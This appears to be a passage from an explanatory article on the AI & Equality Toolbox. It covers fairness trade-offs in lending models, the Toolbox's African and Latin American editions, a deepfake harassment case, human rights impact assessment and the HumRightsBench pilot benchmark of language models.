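The bank could also change the loan. Suppose group B consists mostly of farmers who miss monthly payments because their income arrives at harvest. If the bank collected once a year, perhaps 50 of the 100 would repay instead of 40, and the unavoidable conflict between the metrics would shrink by half. A farmer on the design team might have suggested this change, which would not have been apparent from the metrics. SCAI presumably meant changes like this when its announcement promised "non-technical solutions".

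### One data set, two purposes

In module 5, students apply the method to two cases that use the same sub-Saharan African data from the World Bank's Findex survey of how people save, borrow and make payments. The systems in the two cases have the same function and differ only in their objective, yet the A+ Alliance says a human rights-based approach leads to "very different measures" in each.

Two hypothetical systems show how that can happen. Suppose a model predicts which adults are unlikely to have a bank account, and a ministry uses it to decide whom its staff should visit and help to open one. Being on the list is a benefit, so the serious mistake is to leave out someone who has no account, while an unnecessary visit wastes an hour of staff time. The ministry should therefore check that the model finds the same share of women without accounts as of men without accounts, and it can tolerate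 a fair number of false alarms.

A lender buys the same model and refuses loans to people on the list, treating them as poor prospects. The serious mistake here is to list someone who does have an account, so the lender should compare how often that happens to women and to men. It should also give applicants a reason for the refusal and a way to appeal, which the ministry's visitors hardly need to provide. It might well conclude that it should not use the model at all, because lacking an account is often a result of the exclusion that both organisations say they want to end.

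The data and the predictions are identical in the two cases, so nobody could tell from the model which safeguards to use. That is the best argument for starting the method with the objective and choosing fairness metrics later.

### What if a company just fills in the answers?

The method depends on people answering its questions in good faith. On the podcast, Byford said that a company's real intention might be to make as much money as possible by tricking people into buying things, and that nobody is checking.

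Kraft-Buchman replied that no company would write that down. It would say it wanted "the best pizza delivery in the shortest amount of time". Working through the stages with that aim, its staff might notice that they were collecting customers' private data and reconsider. She compared an AI system to someone handing out pencils to some people and pens to others. If the people in charge have to say who gets which, she argued, they become responsible for the decision, and they "may not be proud of it". She said this "might be a good first step".

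Her reply is convincing for careless companies. The emergency-room designers in her story meant well, and a direct question about who rarely sees a doctor might have been enough. Her reply is much weaker against a cynical company, which can write down the respectable purpose, answer every question in the same spirit and carry on as before. The company would then have a file of thoughtful answers to show a regulator or journalist.

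Kraft-Buchman also argued that involving the people affected leads to a better product, which would give even a selfish company a reason to do it. That is probably often true, but the argument fails when the people a system harms are not the ones paying for it. This is the case for much of the AI that worries human rights organisations, such as systems that refuse people loans or put patients at the back of a queue.

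Written answers would be more useful if outsiders could check them against what the system does. A government buying an AI system can force the company to open its files by making the answers part of the contract, but a course has no such power.

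## The community, regional editions and work on language models, 2024 to 2026

Kraft-Buchman told Byford that people who took the online course wanted to keep talking afterwards. Women at the Table runs a community for them on Circle, a commercial platform for online groups. In October 2024 Kraft-Buchman said it had more than 350 members in 57 countries (she said 59 later in the same interview), or about six per country. They included AI researchers, anthropologists, activists and legal scholars.

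Members have a discussion forum, talks on new books by their authors, and Open Studios, where one person presents research and the others discuss it. Emma Kallina presented her doctoral work there, and a climate activist from Myanmar was due to speak about gender and water in the Mekong region. The OECD entry also lists community publications. As examples of joint writing, Kraft-Buchman cited two responses to public consultations, one on UNESCO's guidelines and one for the NTIA, which advises the US government on telecommunications policy. She did not say whether UNESCO or the NTIA changed anything in response. She said the core drafting team almost always included people from several continents, without anyone planning it.

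The team had also collected too many use cases to fit into one course. By then it was planning separate editions for regions and sectors.

### The African edition

Women at the Table made the first regional edition with the African Centre for Technology Studies in Kenya. They launched it on 8 September 2025, according to A+ Alliance's *The African AI & Equality Toolbox Launch* (2025), and followed it with the one-hour webinars on the six stages. The edition keeps the Toolbox's questions for developers and adds African cases, a human rights impact assessment, and an explicit commitment to feminist and decolonial principles. In practice, the decolonial part mostly means that communities, rather than foreign donors or suppliers, define the problem. The feminist part starts from the A+ Alliance's observation that women often do most of the farming and caregiving, yet few of them design the AI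 systems meant for those fields.

Code for Africa, which now leads the A+ Alliance jointly with Women at the Table, researched one of the first cases, on harassment, in eleven countries. According to the A+ Alliance's *When AI Becomes a Weapon*, deepfake videos in January 2025 showed the Ethiopian mayor Adanech Abiebie in invented intimate scenes with political leaders. They reached more than 562,000 viewers within hours. TikTok's recommendation system counted shares and laughing emojis as signs of interest, so it showed the videos to more people. In Cameroon, Brenda Biya, the president's daughter, faced a coordinated campaign after she spoke publicly about her sexual orientation. Thirty-four copy-and-paste Facebook posts drew about eight million views without triggering the platform's defences.

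The A+ Alliance reports that controversial content about women and LGBTQ+ people gets 15% to 20% more engagement than ordinary content. This advantage can compound. If a platform shows a post in rounds and widens the audience each time in proportion to engagement, then after ten rounds a post with a 15% advantage would have an audience about four times as large as an ordinary post's (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4). Real recommendation systems are more complicated, but this is roughly how a campaign can reach millions of people without buying an advertisement.

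The case fits the Toolbox's stages. The platforms' objective was engagement instead of safety, and their teams lacked people from the communities at risk. Moderation systems trained on Western data missed "woubi" and "lélé", French-language slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Tests did not cover harassment. Once the systems were running, moderators reacted too slowly, since 80% of the engagement with a post came within 48 hours.

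The A+ Alliance wants platforms to distinguish learning and community building from harassment when they measure engagement, and to detect shared templates and synchronised posting before a campaign spreads. It also wants local experts to help build data sets in African languages, and affected communities to take part in technical decisions. The first proposal seems the most important because it changes what platforms aim for. Detecting templates is riskier because women's rights groups also give supporters a text to copy and a time to post it, so a filter based only on coordination would catch them too. The A+ Alliance does not discuss how to protect these groups' freedom of expression.

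The case study's claim that 90% of the mayor's viewers believed the false story needs caution, because it does not explain how this was measured. Comments and emojis are not enough to establish what half a million mostly silent people believed. The case study also diagnoses problems in products that other companies built, so it demonstrates the Toolbox's questions well but is not an example of a developer changing a system after answering them.

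### The impact assessment

The A+ Alliance says the African edition's human rights impact assessment came from work with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Kraft-Buchman had told Byford in 2024 that the plan was to fit the institute's own assessment into the Toolbox's method. She did not name the document, but it is probably the assessment in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022), which the institute wrote for the Council of Europe.

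The assurance framework combines risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, impact assessment, and measures to reduce harm and document the result. The lender in rural Ghana might go through it like this:

1. It studies the setting to decide how much scrutiny the project needs. Farmers with no other source of credit have more to lose than people choosing a film.
2. It identifies the people the system could affect and involves them, including a wife whose repayments appear under her husband's name.
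3. It works through their rights one by one and asks how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could repair it.
4. It changes the design, makes someone responsible for each remaining risk, and keeps evidence that others can check.

The institute submitted its proposal in September 2021. The Council of Europe later adopted HUDERIA, a methodology that grew out of the proposal, for both public bodies and companies. Thais and colleagues describe HUDERIA as guidance, so a lender would use it by choice unless a law or contract required it.

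Kraft-Buchman wants the assessment to start "ex ante", before anyone builds the system, and the team to keep checking its work against the assessment. Before development, the lender can still decide to offer drought insurance instead of credit. A year later, it has paid for data and engineers, and its managers will be looking for reasons to launch. However, the team can't measure how often the model will wrongly refuse women before there is a model, so they have to return to that question during testing.

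### Chile, Geneva and the world of work

Kraft-Buchman announced three other editions in October 2024, of which the Latin American one has appeared. Women at the Table made it in Spanish with CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, and borrowed the workshop structure of the African edition. A+ Alliance's *The Latin American AI & Equality Toolbox Introduction* lists a launch alongside the later African webinars, which places it in autumn 2025. The A+ Alliance promises regional use cases, but its announcement names none. It also hopes translation will create a shared vocabulary, which is difficult because Spanish has no exact equivalent of "accountability", one of the Toolbox's core principles. Translators have to choose between *responsabilidad*, which is broader, and *rendición de cuentas*, which is closer to giving an account of oneself.

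The public sector edition grew out of an unusual request from the canton of Geneva, which asked what would happen if it looked for residents who were missing out on services they were entitled to. Kraft-Buchman told Byford that governments mostly use automated decisions to exclude people. Eligibility rules would still apply in Geneva's plan, but the aim would be to connect people to help. As with the imaginary ministry that looked for people without bank accounts, false alarms would do little harm. But some rights would still conflict. The canton might have to combine tax, health and housing records to find these residents, and some of them may have avoided a service because they did not want officials to look so closely.

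According to the OECD entry, the team has taught the method in Geneva's public sector, among other places, and offers tailored workshops to other public bodies. The third planned edition, on the world of work, was to cover recruitment and the surveillance of workers, with the International Labour Organization as "knowledge partner". It is unclear whether this edition or a separate one for the public sector has come out.

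### From standards to a benchmark

Women at the Table also took its work to UN meetings on technical standards, which can shape a product before its developers use any checklist. On 10 July 2025 Kraft-Buchman spoke in Geneva at a session organised by OHCHR with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* (2025). Peggy Hicks of OHCHR asked standards bodies to carry out human rights due diligence by identifying the risks, building the findings into their procedures, tracking whether this works and communicating what they have done. Karen McCabe of IEEE, an engineering association that writes standards, said it was difficult to turn broad rights into measurable engineering requirements. Kypraiou had encountered the same difficulty in 2021.

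Kraft-Buchman presented a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. Her team had found none based on international human rights law. It had used some leftover money to hire physicists from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to help test five large language models on five rights: privacy, due process, non-discrimination, social protection and health. The work had only just begun. She hoped that companies would test their models with the benchmark, and that a city buying AI for social protection could choose the model that did best on that right. The ITU's outcome document lists the benchmark among new initiatives, but this does not show that any standards body has adopted it.

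HumRightsBench, a pilot published in 2026 by Thais and colleagues, including Kraft-Buchman, is very probably the first result of this project. It covers four models and one right, the right to water, which was not among the original five. Due process and education are next.

Each scenario is invented but realistic. In one, thousands of people in an informal settlement called Aqualess Heights depend on a few communal taps that are often dry. The government has a "Water for All" policy but spends its budget on large industrial projects. A model has to identify the kind of failure (in two multiple-choice questions), recall the rule that applies, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies. The four steps adapt a method that law students learn for analysing a case. Thais and colleagues replaced the usual last step, a conclusion, with remedies because human rights workers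 seldom deliver a verdict of guilty or innocent.

| Share of answers marked correct | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the failure, first question | 52% | 47% | 54% | 39% |
| Identify the failure, second question | 68% | 60% | 71% | 52% |
| Recall the rule | 72% | 77% | 77% | 49% |
| Rank the rules | 23% | 18% | 24% | 3% |
| Propose remedies | 55% | 52% | 63% | 53% |

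The three commercial models were better at recalling the rule than at recognising what had gone wrong. Thais and colleagues find this worrying because a mistake in identifying the problem carries through to the later steps. For example, a ministry that mistakes a budget failure for a broken pipe would try to repair the pipe and leave the budget failure unresolved.

The low ranking scores owe a good deal to strict marking. The measure is Kendall's τ:

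τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A model needs a score of 0.7 to pass. Five rules make ten pairs, so a model passes with one reversed pair, which scores (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, and fails with two, which score (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A random order would pass about 4% of the time with five rules and about 1.5% with seven, so Qwen did no better than chance. Thais and colleagues acknowledge that the task goes only slightly beyond recalling rules, and they are replacing it.

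The remedies scores are much less reliable and are not a sound basis for choosing a model. A program converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how close it is to a reference answer. To set the pass mark, two people rated 40 answers. Their agreement on which ones should pass was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Thais and colleagues tested the program on answers they had not used to set the pass mark, its agreement with the human verdict was only 0.12.

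Three of the benchmark's nine scenarios received no expert ratings because too many reviewers dropped out, so the paper's description of the benchmark as "expert-validated" also needs qualifying. The models tested in May 2026 included a GPT-5 version from August 2025, so the scores don't describe the strongest models of December 2026. Thais and colleagues call their results exploratory, which seems right.

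The benchmark is separate from the Toolbox, although Kraft-Buchman leads both and the paper lists her affiliation as "AI and Equality". It tests language models, whereas the Toolbox is used to teach people. The benchmark covers knowledge of rights but not whether a model's answers respect them. For example, a model could explain the right to water perfectly and still give worse advice to someone with a foreign name.

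### From loan applicants to chatbots and agents

The Toolbox's main coding exercise has a clear purpose, a yes-or-no decision and a record of who repaid their loans. A general-purpose language model has none of these until someone applies it to a specific task. A bank that uses one to approve loans can count approvals and refusals by gender and apply the same fairness metrics, but it can't reweigh the training data, because another company trained the model. When a customer asks a chatbot whether to take a loan, there is no approval to count, and two differently worded answers may both be reasonable.

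A better test for a chatbot is to change one detail at a time. Thais and colleagues designed their scenarios so that researchers can vary the place or the affected group and see whether the model's reasoning changes. A bank could do the same by changing a customer's name or sex. This extends an idea the Toolbox teaches about fairness, that a system should treat similar people similarly.

The rights carry over more easily than the metrics. Raman and colleagues show that much AI research already describes harms to rights, often without legal language. Research on bias concerns equality, and research on decisions nobody can contest concerns due process. Research on data extraction concerns privacy, and research on how AI shapes the supply of information concerns freedom of expression.

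AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, raise further questions. Suppose Geneva used an agent to find residents who were missing out on a benefit and fill in their applications. Comparing its success rates for men and women would not show whether it had opened medical files it did not need or submitted forms without residents' consent. The canton would have to decide which records the agent may open, which steps need a person's consent and who can stop it partway through. The Toolbox's questions about power and consent are relevant to these decisions, but its loan exercise gives students no practice in setting such limits.

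Different companies also handle different stages of the lifecycle. According to Tech Policy Press, language model companies that assess human rights risks at all mostly do so at deployment. By then, the developer has made the choices about data and training that the Toolbox covers in its third and fourth stages. A hospital buying the finished model can't change those choices, but it can still decide what to use the model for, test it with patients, and reject it if the supplier won't explain how it was made.
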